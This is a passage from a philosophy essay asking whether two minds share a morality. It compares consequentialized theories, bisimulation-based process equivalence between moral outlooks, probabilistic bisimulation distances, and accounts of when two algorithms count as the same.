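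The recipe also works in reverse. Benjamin Sachs suggested turning a consequentialist theory into a deontological one (a theory of duties and prohibitions) by writing down a "DO" or a "DON'T" for each of its verdicts. The result is much like the table of 200 stored answers, and Baumann finds such a list barely recognizable as a moral theory. Portmore's neater method turns utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity as an end in itself exactly when it counts everyone's interests equally in maximizing utility.

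### Theories that resist the recipe

Brown argues that some theories have no consequentialist counterpart. He defines consequentialism broadly, as the view that there is a single ranking of all possible worlds and that an act is right exactly when the world it would bring about ranks at least as high as every available alternative. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions. Which acts are right must not depend on who is choosing, which excludes theories that give different people different aims. There must be no moral dilemmas, because any finite set of ranked worlds has at least one at the top. And if it is right to bring about one world and wrong to bring about another in some choice, it must be wrong to bring about the second in every choice where the first is available.

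Brown calls the last condition dominance. It holds for consequentialists because they must rank the right world above the wrong one, and adding or removing other options doesn't change that ranking. But a less demanding relative of utilitarianism counts an option as right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

| World | Well-being | Verdict when the third option is worth 120 | Verdict when the third option is worth 60 |
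|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | right | right |
| B | 80 | wrong | right |

In the first choice the threshold is 96, so A passes and B fails. In the second the threshold is 80, so both pass. No ranking can produce these verdicts, because it would have to rank A both above B and equal to B. Sen's example of the polite guest raises the same difficulty.

Consequentializers have several replies. Dreier's thesis covers only plausible theories, and he considers theories with dilemmas implausible. Martin Peterson would allow rankings that go in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is worse than something. A third reply is to redescribe the options. If "the medium piece when a bigger one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" are different options, a ranking can put them in different places. Dietrich and List show that this always works if the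 description of each option includes the whole situation. But each option then occurs in only one choice, and the ranking only restates the theory's verdicts.

I think Brown is right that the recipe has limits, at least if a ranking is supposed to be informative. But his result, that some moralities have no consequentialist twin, leaves open whether twins are the same morality. One clear pair of twins is enough to raise that question.

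### One theory or two?

Dreier thinks that two moral theories that agree on every possible case are the same theory. He calls them "notational variants", like reports that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Schroeder quotes an example based on John Rawls, who held that equality helps to make an act right without making its outcome good. Someone else might say that equality helps to make an act right because it makes the outcome good. If equality affects what both of them do in exactly the same way, they seem to disagree only about the word "good".

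This reflects a suspicion that Dreier traces to the philosopher Philippa Foot. He doubts that we have any notion of a good outcome, independent of moral theory, that is definite enough to be distinguished from our notion of what we should choose. If he is right, calling an outcome best means little more than that we should choose it, and every theory could describe its right acts as those with the best outcomes.

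Portmore consequentializes theories too, but he rejects this conclusion. He thinks a moral theory should identify which acts are right and explain what makes them right, and twins can differ in their explanations. Critics of consequentializing often claim that it reverses the true explanation. W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, this is because it is wrong to break them. On the consequentialist version, breaking a promise is wrong because the outcome is worse.

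Schroeder adds an argument about structure, using a theory that Robert Nozick described. Under this theory, people should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can offset another's loss, while the prohibition only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to call happiness "good" and not to use that word for obedience to the prohibition.

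This reply seems good. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the rest of physics unchanged, including the explanation of why water boils, whereas converting the Rule judge into the Infinite-price judge replaces a prohibition with a quantity. Also, Dreier's example is persuasive because equality plays the same role in both theories, not merely because their verdicts match. The two theories therefore have the same structure, which is a stronger condition than extensional sameness.

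Another objection is that the consequentialist twin's ranking can't explain the other theory's verdicts because it is derived from them. Paul Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel". In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann replies that this is a fact about how philosophers found the theory, and that someone could have arrived at the same ranking independently. The reply is even stronger for minds than for theories, because a person who really did treat using a victim as an infinite loss would reach the verdicts that way, without consulting anyone else's prohibition.

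### Separating verdicts from reasons

Dietrich and List built a formal model that describes a theory's verdicts and its reasons separately. In their notation, K is a situation in which someone has to choose, [K] is the set of available options, and R(K) is the set of permitted options. They call R a rightness function. Two theories with the same rightness function are extensionally the same.

A theory's reasons have two parts in the model, which are the properties that matter in each situation and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. To obtain a verdict, one takes each option, disregards the properties that don't matter, and compares what is left. If N(x, K) stands for the properties of option x that matter in K, then

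R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every y in [K]}.

The polite guest now fits, because the only property that matters is politeness, which a piece of cake has only in relation to the other pieces. The toy judges also fit if each case is a choice between an act and doing nothing.

| | Rule judge | Infinite-price judge |
|---|---|---|
| Properties that matter | using a victim; intervening without saving more people than one kills | the value of the outcome in lives |
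| How they weigh | an option with either property loses to doing nothing, which has neither | the higher value wins |
| Verdicts | the same | the same |

Dietrich and List conclude that verdicts underdetermine moral theories. They compare this to W. V. Quine's point that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations. Someone who thinks science only has to fit the observations won't mind which theory we choose, and Dreier takes a similar attitude to ethics. But Dietrich and List argue that those who think there are facts about moral reasons should care about the difference between theories that give the same verdicts.

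Under Dietrich and List's model, we still have to decide how to describe cases. If any property can matter, so can "being this option in this situation", and a theory could give every act its own reason. They therefore suggest restricting the model to properties that could plausibly matter. The model also leaves out the order in which a mind carries out its steps, so two minds could weigh the same properties in the same way and still run different algorithms.

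### The honest shopkeeper

Reasons also matter to how we judge people. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts as duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth because duty isn't his motive. Many philosophers who reject the rest of Kant's ethics agree that a person who does the right thing for the wrong reason lacks something.

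As it stands, the shopkeeper example does not count against extensional sameness. If overcharging children became profitable and safe, this shopkeeper would presumably start doing it, while a conscientious one would not, so the two already differ on possible cases. Barbara Herman, a leading interpreter of Kant, sees this as part of the problem with the shopkeeper's motive, which leads to honest conduct only because circumstances happen to make honesty profitable.

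To test the criterion, suppose a shopkeeper cares only about being rewarded and believes that God always rewards honesty and punishes fraud. He would never cheat anyone. Most people would probably still think less of him than of a shopkeeper who is honest out of respect for the customers, although both would act the same way in every possible sale.

One can reply that moral worth is a judgment about the agent, not about the content of the agent's morality. Both shopkeepers agree that it is wrong to overcharge a child, and they would agree about every other transaction. A driver who fears a fine and a driver who worries about pedestrians obey the same speed limit. Only one person in each pair may deserve praise for following the rule, but that may not matter to whether the two share a morality.

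The reply works if the shopkeeper's hope of reward explains only why he does what he already considers right. It is less convincing if his reason is also his account of what makes fraud wrong. Suppose he thinks fraud is wrong only because God forbids it, while his competitor thinks it is wrong because it treats customers with contempt. They disagree about a moral question, though not about any transaction, and someone who shares Portmore's view of moral theories will count this as a difference in content. If God could not have willed otherwise, they will agree about every possible case. But the shopkeeper could still become convinced that God permits fraud, and he would then have to accept that cheating a child is permissible. His competitor could accept the same claim about God and still think that cheating the child is wrong.

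## Does it matter how each mind would respond to argument?

Two minds can agree on every case today and still respond differently to an argument, as the religious shopkeeper and his competitor do. Suppose Vera and Paul at first judge every case as the Rule judge does. Someone then argues that a death is equally bad whether or not the act uses the person who dies, so only the numbers should matter. Vera is unmoved, but Paul drops the ban on using a victim and from then on permits any act that saves more people than it kills. Before the argument, both forbade the surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five. Now Paul permits it.

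If we compare only their verdicts at each time, Vera and Paul had the same morality in the morning and different ones in the evening. Under process equivalence, they differed all along, and the argument only revealed the difference. Anyone choosing between them for a hospital's ethics committee has reason to care about that difference, because other members will make arguments too.

### Outlooks and moves

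Computer scientists use a labelled transition system to describe a system that changes as it runs. The transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels, and labelled arrows from one state to another. In a model of a mind, the states are moral outlooks and the labels are arguments or facts that the mind might hear. An arrow labelled *a* from outlook *p* to outlook *p′* means that a mind in *p* can move to *p′* on hearing *a*. An argument that would leave the mind unmoved has no arrow. Each outlook also includes a verdict on every case.

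A relation *B*, which is just a list of pairs of outlooks, is a bisimulation if three things hold for every pair (*p*, *q*) on the list:

1. *p* and *q* give the same verdict on every case.
2. For every arrow labelled *a* from *p* to some *p′*, there is an arrow labelled *a* from *q* to some *q′*, and (*p′*, *q′*) is also on the list.
3. For every arrow labelled *a* from *q* to some *q′*, there is an arrow labelled *a* from *p* to some *p′*, and (*p′*, *q′*) is also on the list.

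Two outlooks are bisimilar, or process equivalent, if a bisimulation pairs them. The second and third conditions are the standard definition given in *Bisimulation as a Logical Relation* (Hermida, Reddy and colleagues, 2020). David Park formulated it in 1981, refining ideas from Robin Milner. Sangiorgi (2011) reports in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* that researchers in modal logic and set theory discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time.

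Under the definition, we can propose any list of pairs of outlooks and then check it, which avoids the apparent circularity of saying that equivalent outlooks are those that lead to equivalent outlooks. Working backwards from a final outlook wouldn't always avoid this problem, because a mind that people can argue back and forth forever has no final outlook. For a finite system, we can also start by grouping all outlooks with the same verdicts. We then split any group whose members can move to different groups on hearing the same argument, and repeat until nothing splits. Vera's and Paul's morning outlooks begin in the same group but separate in the next round, because the argument can move Paul to a different group and can't move Vera.

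Pous and Sangiorgi (2019) note in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements* that the definition can also be read as a game. A challenger picks either mind and moves it along an arrow, and a defender must find a matching move for the other mind. The two minds are bisimilar if the defender can always find one. Here the challenger wins immediately by moving Paul.

People also change their minds by thinking, without hearing anything new. A variant called weak bisimilarity treats such internal steps as invisible. If Paul drops the ban immediately and his sister drops it after a week of private reflection, weak bisimilarity can still count them as matching.

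Someone has to choose the labels, just as someone has to choose which cases count. Suppose the labels include every string of words that a person could hear. Then a gullible person and a careful one with the same moral views will have different moralities, because some fallacies would fool only one of them. It seems better to include only genuine arguments, but people disagree about which those are. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats the standard for what counts as an argument as itself part of a person's morality. (Which changes of outlook count as corrections is a separate question.)

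### Two people hear the same testimony

Process equivalence can separate minds that have the same possible histories. The textbook example is a pair of systems, *a*.(*b* + *c*) and *a*.*b* + *a*.*c*. The first does *a* and can then do either *b* or *c*. The second can do *a* in two ways, one that leaves only *b* possible and one that leaves only *c*. Both systems allow the same complete sequences, *ab* and *ac*, so computer scientists call them trace equivalent.

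Ruth and Omar have no view about assisted dying. Both hear a terminally ill patient explain why she wants to die (*a*). Later they may accept the argument that people are entitled to decide about their own deaths (*b*), or the argument that legal assisted dying would put pressure on vulnerable patients (*c*). After the testimony Ruth is still undecided, and whichever argument she hears next will persuade her. Omar also says he is undecided, but the testimony has already committed him to one side, and only the argument for that side will now persuade him. Which side it was depended on whether the patient reminded him of his father or his grandmother.

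| | Outlook after the testimony | Possible histories |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | open to both arguments | *ab*, *ac* |
| Omar | open only to *b*, or open only to *c* | *ab*, *ac* |

If we recorded only the arguments that persuaded Ruth and Omar, each would have the same two possible histories. *Information, Processes and Games* (Abramsky, 2016) describes testing the two systems by pressing buttons marked *b* and *c* after *a* has happened. In the first system either button works, and in the second only one does. Similarly, a friend who wants Ruth to support assisted dying can succeed by talking to her first, but with Omar it may already be too late to persuade him.

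Ruth and Omar are therefore not process equivalent. If the challenger moves Ruth along *a*, the defender has to choose one of Omar's two outlooks. The challenger then moves Ruth along whichever argument that outlook rejects.

Abramsky also describes a logic, due to Matthew Hennessy and Milner, for stating such differences. The formula ⟨*a*⟩(⟨*b*⟩true ∧ ⟨*c*⟩true) means "it is possible to do *a* and reach a state in which both *b* and *c* are possible". This is true of Ruth and false of Omar. Under suitable conditions, two states are bisimilar exactly when the same formulas are true of both. If two minds are not process equivalent, then some statement about possible responses is true of only one of them. Such a statement is hard to test on people, because we can't return Omar to the state he was in before he first heard the testimony.

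It is less clear whether Ruth and Omar have different moralities before the testimony. Each might end up on either side, but Ruth's conclusion will depend on the arguments she hears, while Omar's will depend on a chance resemblance. Anyone who thinks that being open to reasons is part of having a morality should count that as a moral difference.

### When hearing the same thing always has the same effect

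The example works because the same testimony can leave Omar in two different outlooks. This cannot happen in a deterministic system, where each state has at most one arrow for each label. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, states the well-known result that bisimilarity and trace equivalence coincide for deterministic systems.

For the proof, we pair two outlooks whenever they allow the same sequences of arguments, with the same verdicts along the way. Suppose *p* and *q* are paired and the argument *a* takes *p* to *p′*. Then *a* is also possible from *q*, and it leads to only one outlook, *q′*. The sequences possible from *p′* are those from *p* that start with *a*, with that first *a* removed, and the same holds for *q′* and *q*. So *p′* and *q′* are also paired, and the pairing is a bisimulation.

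For deterministic minds, process equivalence is therefore extensional sameness with a longer input. The input is a case together with everything the mind has heard before it, in order. Vera and Paul give the same verdict on the surgeon but different verdicts on "the surgeon, after the argument about numbers". A defender of extensional sameness could reasonably say that the criterion was right and we had left out part of the input. *Reactive concurrent programming revisited* reports that the two notions also coincide for a family of deterministic programs, and remarks that this considerably reduces the debate over which is right.

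Vaandrager uses "deterministic" to describe how a system reacts to outside stimuli, which has little to do with free will. He contrasts this with a dictionary definition on which determinism means that earlier events fix all human choices. Ruth could still reach either of two conclusions, but she is deterministic in his sense because what she hears next will settle which one she reaches.

Omar might also be deterministic if we described him in more detail, since his memories and his mood that morning may have fixed how he would react to the patient. If the model's states included those details, each state would have only one arrow for the testimony, and there would be two possible Omars with different sequences. Process equivalence is therefore stricter than agreement on all sequences only if what a mind hears really doesn't determine its next outlook, or if our description omits whatever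 does determine it.

### Hearing arguments in a different order

Even a deterministic mind may reach different conclusions if it hears the same arguments in a different order. We can still compare two minds by comparing their conclusions for each order. But this dependence on order is a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants a person's "should" to refer to one thing.

Yudkowsky discussed this with Toby Ord in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Ord suggested that for each person P there is a question, Q_P, such that "I should X" means that X answers Q_P. Ord then asked where Q_P comes from. If P's preferences change, did P mean something different by "should" before the change, or was P wrong either before or after it?

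Yudkowsky replied that he regards Q_P as "an initial state that includes the specification of how it changes". Such a state is very close to a moral outlook in a labelled transition system. He used a separate name, EV_Q_P, for the result of extrapolating from that state through the arguments P might hear.

Ord tested the distinction with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. The only arguments that would change her values would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. Her extrapolated question, EV_Q_Mary, may well be "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?", and Yudkowsky thought that "should" ought to refer to the extrapolated version.

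On this answer, Mary's "should" refers to the same thing as the "should" of someone who already cares about everyone's pleasure and always will. The two people are not process equivalent, because they give different verdicts today. Yudkowsky compares where two people would end up, while process equivalence also compares every step on the way. Both approaches distinguish Mary from an egoist whom no argument would move.

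Ord also asked whether two good changes could add up to a bad one. A person's values today might approve of a first change, and the new values might approve of a second, even though today's values would reject the final result. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization.

Yudkowsky conceded, however, that there may be no single outlook a person would end up with. Humans are not very coherent to begin with, and hearing things in different orders might lead the same person into "distinct attractors", meaning outlooks that a mind settles into and doesn't leave. Defining EV_Q_P therefore requires choosing an order or some other procedure. Yudkowsky held that this choice is itself a moral judgment and has to come from Q_P, since EV_Q_P isn't defined until the choice has been made.

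Richard Chappell raised the same point as an objection. Suppose Bob could be corrected in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would keep whatever else he heard. Chappell thought that on Yudkowsky's account there could be no fact about which conclusion Bob's original morality implied. He also expected such situations to be very common, in which case there may be no facts about what anyone's morality is.

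Yudkowsky suggested following all the paths, superposing the results, and checking how far they cohere. He thought this was necessary mainly for a superintelligent AI, which could search a huge number of argument sequences, and that people advising one another needn't worry much about order. Suppose Bob could hear two arguments in either order, one about bodily autonomy and one about the value of potential lives. If he hears the autonomy argument first, he becomes permanently convinced that abortion is permissible, but if he hears it second, he becomes permanently convinced that abortion is wrong. He remains opposed to slavery in either case. Superposing the paths therefore gives an answer about slavery but not about abortion.

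This proposal replaces Chappell's worry with a more limited one, since Bob's morality would have definite verdicts wherever the paths agree. But it is only a sketch. Bob could hear twenty arguments in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, and it isn't obvious that all should count equally. If one order in a million leads him to defend slavery, he has a clear verdict on slavery if the majority of paths decides, but none if every path must agree. A commenter asked what coherence among the paths would mean, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument.

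I think Chappell's objection is a serious problem for the fixed-computation view but not for process equivalence. Bob and Sally could respond to every argument in the same way, and have the same attractors, even if there is no fact about what their shared morality finally implies about abortion. But Yudkowsky wanted the shared computation to guarantee that at least one of them is mistaken when they disagree, and it can't do that for abortion if it has no output there.

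### Almost the same responses

Probably no two people would respond identically to every argument, so if sharing a morality required exact process equivalence, everyone would have a different one. Allowing small differences would help, and computer scientists have developed a way to measure them.

The first step is to allow for chance, as Kim Larsen and Arne Skou did in 1991 when they defined probabilistic bisimulation. Two states match under this definition if, for every label, they have the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) object that the probabilities must agree exactly, even though they usually come from experiments or rough estimates. Building on work by Josée Desharnais and others, they replace this all-or-nothing test with a distance that is zero when two states are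 bisimilar and small when they are nearly so.

Ferns and colleagues were studying systems that collect rewards, and their distance combines the difference in immediate reward with the difference in what happens next. If we put verdicts in place of rewards, the distance between outlooks *p* and *q* is

d(*p*, *q*) = the largest value, over all arguments *a*, of (1 − *w*) × V(*p*, *q*) + *w* × T<sub>*a*</sub>(*p*, *q*).

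Here V is the share of cases on which the two outlooks now give different verdicts, and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. After *a*, each mind has a probability distribution over its possible next outlooks. T<sub>*a*</sub> is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance moved. That distance is also d, so the formula refers to itself. The solution is the smallest d that satisfies the formula, which a computer can approximate by starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

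Suppose Paul now has only a 60% chance of dropping the ban when he hears the argument about numbers, and that if the argument fails the first time, it will never persuade him. Nina is the same, except that her chance is 65%. Vera will never drop the ban, and Dan already has. The ban affects the verdict in 40% of the cases under comparison, so V between Vera and Dan is 0.4. Neither will change their mind, so d between them is also 0.4.

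Paul and Nina agree now. To make Nina's future match Paul's, we have to move 5 percentage points of probability from Dan's outlook to Vera's. Those outlooks are 0.4 apart, so the work is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. With *w* = 0.5, the distance between Paul and Nina is 0.01.

| Paul's distance from | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nina, who has a 65% chance of dropping the ban | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Vera, who never will | 0.120 | 0.216 |
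| Dan, who already has | 0.280 | 0.184 |

With *w* = 0.5, Paul is closer to Vera, who shares his present verdicts, but with *w* = 0.9 he is closer to Dan, whom he will probably come to agree with. The mathematics doesn't determine which weight is right. A low weight suits a colleague who needs Paul's verdict this afternoon, while a high one suits someone interested in what Paul would think after hearing more. Researchers are also studying versions that don't discount the future, as in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

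If we allow a tolerance, however, two people can each have the same morality as a third without having the same morality as each other, which is not how we normally expect sameness to work. Suppose two people share a morality if the distance between them is at most 0.01, with *w* = 0.5. Suppose also that there are 21 people whose chance of dropping the ban rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. Each person shares a morality with the next, but the first and the last do not share one, because they are 0.2 apart.

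### Exact, inexact and approximate copies

It may be better to give these looser relations their own names. Angius and Primiero (2018), in *The logic of identity and copy for computational artefacts*, do this for programs, using bisimulation and a one-way version of it, simulation. One system simulates another if it can match every move the other makes, even if the other can't match all of its moves.

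| Relation | What the copy does | Works in both directions | Carries over along a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | all and only what the original does | yes | yes |
| Inexact copy | everything the original does, and perhaps more | no | yes |
| Approximate copy | some of what the original does | yes | no |

In these terms, Ruth is an inexact copy of Omar. Whichever argument the testimony leaves him open to, she can match him by staying open to both and then accepting the one he accepts. He can't match her, because after the testimony he is open to only one of them. Paul is also an inexact copy of someone who never hears the argument about numbers, if we compare only the moves that person would make. Vera is not an inexact copy of either Paul or Dan.

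Ordinary copying also has a direction, from an original to something made to resemble it. Angius and Primiero acknowledge that their purely logical relations leave this direction out. The omission seems to be an advantage when comparing moralities, since two people can share a morality without either having learned it from the other.

Angius and Primiero compare programs by their specifications, which describe the states a program goes through but not how to write it. Their example is two programs that compute factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), one written in Pascal and one in C. The instructions differ but the specification is the same, so in their view one program can count as an exact copy of the other.

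## Does the internal procedure have to match, and in how much detail?

Process equivalence compares verdicts and changes of outlook, but not how a mind gets from a case to a verdict. If no argument could move either the Rule judge or the Infinite-price judge, the two would be process equivalent. They would still not be intensionally the same, because their procedures differ. To apply intensional sameness, we need a relation between programs that is stricter than computing the same function and looser than having the same text.

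A stricter relation than computing the same function can be easier to check. No general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function. But the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of* describes a simplified kind of program, the Yanov scheme. Two Yanov schemes are equivalent if they can carry out exactly the same sequences of operations, and an algorithm can always determine whether they do.

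### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Blass and colleagues add a third version of Euclid's method to the two described earlier. It replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one. When we divide 48 by 18, the remainder is 12, because the last multiple of 18 before 48 is 36. But the nearest multiple is 54, which is 6 away. All three versions find that 6 is the largest number that divides both 48 and 18.

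| Version | Pairs of numbers along the way | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division | (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) | 3 |
| Subtraction | (48, 18), (30, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 6) | 5 |
| Nearest multiple | (48, 18), (18, 6) | 2 |

Each step replaces one pair with the next, except the last, which outputs 6. The subtraction version goes through every pair in the division version, plus extra pairs while it works out a remainder, so the two match at a coarse enough level of detail. The nearest-multiple version never reaches 12 and shares only the starting pair and the answer with the division version. Yet mathematicians call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", and they use the same name for a version that works on polynomials.

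Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, argues that the division and subtraction versions are neither the same algorithm nor entirely separate ones. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. But a program that carries out the division version could find remainders by long division instead. Seiller concludes that the relation between an algorithm and its more detailed versions runs in one direction, like that between an original and an inexact copy. Similarly, subtraction is only one way of comparing lives, so a person can compare lives without subtracting.

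### Recursors and state machines

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis thinks that an algorithm is a mathematical object in its own right. His main example is mergesort, which sorts a list by sorting each half and merging the results. In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moschovakis (2000) asks which machine mergesort is. One machine might sort the first half first, another might start with the second half, and a third might sort both at once. There is no reason to identify mergesort with one of these machines rather than another, so it can't be any one of them. Saying that they all implement mergesort presupposes the notion we are trying to define.

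His answer is that the equations defining mergesort determine a single object, which he calls a recursor. In the version that Moschovakis, in *On founding the theory of algorithms*, sets out, a recursor has three parts:

- a set *D* of partial solutions, ordered by how much information they contain
- a transition mapping *τ*, which takes an input *x* and a partial solution *d* and returns another partial solution, *τ*(*x*, *d*)
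- a value mapping, which reads the output from a partial solution.

The output comes from the least informative *d* for which *d* = *τ*(*x*, *d*), so that applying *τ* again adds nothing. For mergesort, a partial solution is a record of how to sort some lists. Starting from an empty record, *τ* first adds the lists with at most one item, then uses those to add the lists with two, and so on. (A real machine would sort only the lists it needed.)

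Two recursors represent the same algorithm if they are isomorphic. This means that a mapping π pairs their partial solutions one to one, preserves the order, and satisfies two equations for every *x* and *d*:

π(*τ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *d*)) = *τ*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, π(*d*))

value<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *d*) = value<sub>2</sub>(*x*, π(*d*))

In other words, matching partial solutions lead to matching partial solutions and give the same output.

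Isomorphism is a demanding condition. Moschovakis imagines an algorithm A that computes the first billion prime numbers. A second algorithm adds 2 and 2 and then runs A, and a third runs A twice in parallel and returns one of the results. No two of the three have isomorphic recursors. By this standard, someone who added 2 and 2 before each moral judgment would have a different morality from someone who didn't. Moschovakis accepts that the relation is very fine-grained and that researchers often need coarser ones.

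Blass and Gurevich (2002), in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, object that the equations for mergesort only specify what a sorting function must satisfy. Someone could meet that specification by running quicksort and then checking the result against the equations. The equations describe an algorithm only if we add the instruction to split the list, sort the halves and merge them.

In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Gurevich assumes that every algorithm that works in a sequence of steps has a set of states, a set of initial states, and a transformation that takes each state to the next. Two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same states, the same initial states and the same transformation. Blass and colleagues later call this behavioral equivalence. Under this definition, a program that sets *x* to 1 and then *y* to 2 is not equivalent to one that sets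 *y* first. Gurevich says that whether this is reasonable depends on one's goals. He wanted to prove that a certain kind of abstract machine can imitate every such algorithm step by step, and a stricter definition of equivalence made the theorem stronger.

For other goals, behavioral equivalence can be too strict. Renaming a variable changes a program's states, so the renamed program counts as a different algorithm. Behavioral equivalence can also be too loose, because it ignores what happens within a single step. An example from Blass and colleagues can be recast as two moral judges. One judge asks six yes-or-no questions about each case, and each answer determines the next question. The full tree of possible questions contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. The other judge asks all 63 about every case and then looks up the verdict in a table with 2<sup>63</sup> rows. The judges are behaviorally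 equivalent if judging a case counts as one step, but not if their states also record which questions they have asked.

### The case against a single relation

Blass and colleagues deny that "the same algorithm" has a precise definition, by which they mean an equivalence relation. Such a relation must be transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C.

They first point out that competent people disagree. Some would call the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm the same algorithm, while others would object that the subtraction version is slower and that children can use it before they learn to divide. Self-interest also affects these judgments, since an algorithm's inventor is more likely than someone who publishes a modified version to say that the two are the same.

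One person's answer may also change with their purpose. Suppose program P processes the output of program Q. We can run Q once and store its whole output, which is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we can store nothing and run Q again whenever P needs another character, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with strict limits on time or memory will call these different algorithms. Someone with plenty of both may consider the difference an implementation detail, and a mathematician who wants to use the algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it. Gurevich and Huggins, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, reached a similar conclusion from a dispute over two programs for temporarily storing data. Both produce the same output in exactly the same time, but some observers of their execution could tell them apart.

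Finally, even for one person with one purpose, small changes can add up. Suppose 63 judges use the tree of questions. Judge 1 asks one question at a time. Judge 2 asks the first two questions in the tree together, then continues one at a time from wherever the answers lead. Judge 3 starts with three, and so on up to Judge 63, who asks all 63 at the outset. The difference between any two neighbors looks minor, but Judge 1 needs only six answers to reach a verdict, while Judge 63 collects 63. If neighbors always use the same procedure, transitivity implies that Judge 1 and Judge 63 do too, which few people would accept.

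### What survives the argument

The disagreements and the changes of purpose count only against a single relation meant to serve everyone. Blass and colleagues write that "a global, all-purpose notion" is out of reach, but they expect particular purposes to have their own notions. Yanofsky similarly accepts, in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), that each way of deciding which programs are essentially the same produces a different collection of algorithms. Intensional sameness already includes a choice of grain, so this variation is no objection to it. A hospital that needs quick decisions may care how many questions a doctor asks, while a parent may care only about which considerations a child takes into account.

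The series of judges is a more serious problem, because it arises even after we have fixed the purpose. We can avoid it by choosing an exact grain, such as "asks the same questions in the same order". That relation is transitive, and it counts Judge 20 and Judge 21 as different. But we then have to draw lines where we would ordinarily see no important difference, as we do when we define "adult" as "at least 18 years old".

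We could also measure how far apart two procedures are. Blass and colleagues complained that nobody had a natural measure of distance between programs, and Doubrovinski has since proposed one for programs that compute the same function. The measure uses rules that rewrite a program without changing what it computes. We choose the chain of rules leading from one program to the other whose most complicated rule is as simple as possible. The distance is the length of that rule's shortest description.

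Doubrovinski's definition requires every rule to be safe for all programs, not just for the one we are editing. This prevents a chain of trivial edits from connecting every pair of such programs. Suppose a program contains mergesort, some unused space, and a switch that determines which part runs. We could write quicksort into the unused space one character at a time and then flip the switch. But a simple rule that flipped switches would change what many other programs compute. To flip this switch safely, the rule would have to include information about why these particular pieces of code agree, which makes it complicated.

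On this measure, unlike the one for moral outlooks in the previous section, small distances can't add up to a large one. The distance from A to C is never more than the larger of the distances from A to B and from B to C, so "within a distance of 10" is a transitive relation. Judge 1 and Judge 63 are therefore no further apart than the two neighbors with the widest gap. The measure restores transitivity by accepting the conclusion that seemed absurd, at least if every change between neighbors really is simple. It is also impractical. Doubrovinski proves that for functions with infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can approximate the distance, even one that could find out whether any given program halts.

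### Levels of description in a mind

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might represent the prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary. At the implementational level, it does this with gears or a chip. We can likewise describe a person's morality as a function from cases to verdicts, as a procedure, or as activity in a brain. Extensional criteria of sameness compare the functions, and intensional criteria compare the procedures. Two people could meet both criteria with brains that work quite differently.

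Marr's scheme doesn't determine a grain, because all three versions of Euclid's method belong to his algorithmic level. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) compares Marr's levels with similar schemes by Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson. Pylyshyn's scheme does specify a grain. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. An operation is basic if the mind performs it without carrying out smaller mental steps. Finding the remainder when 48 is divided by 18 may be a basic operation for an adult who remembers that it is 12, but it takes several steps for a child who can only subtract. On this view, the right grain depends on how the mind is built rather than on what is convenient for us.

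Psychologists can't observe these steps directly, so they use evidence such as response times and errors. With 48 and 18, the division version of Euclid's method takes three steps and the subtraction version takes five. With 600 and 6, the division version takes one step and the subtraction version takes 100. If a calculator takes much longer on the second problem than on the first, it is probably subtracting. The comparison between problems matters more than the speed on either one, since a fast machine can subtract 100 times before a slow one has divided once. Errors can be just as informative. A child who says that 52 − 17 is 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

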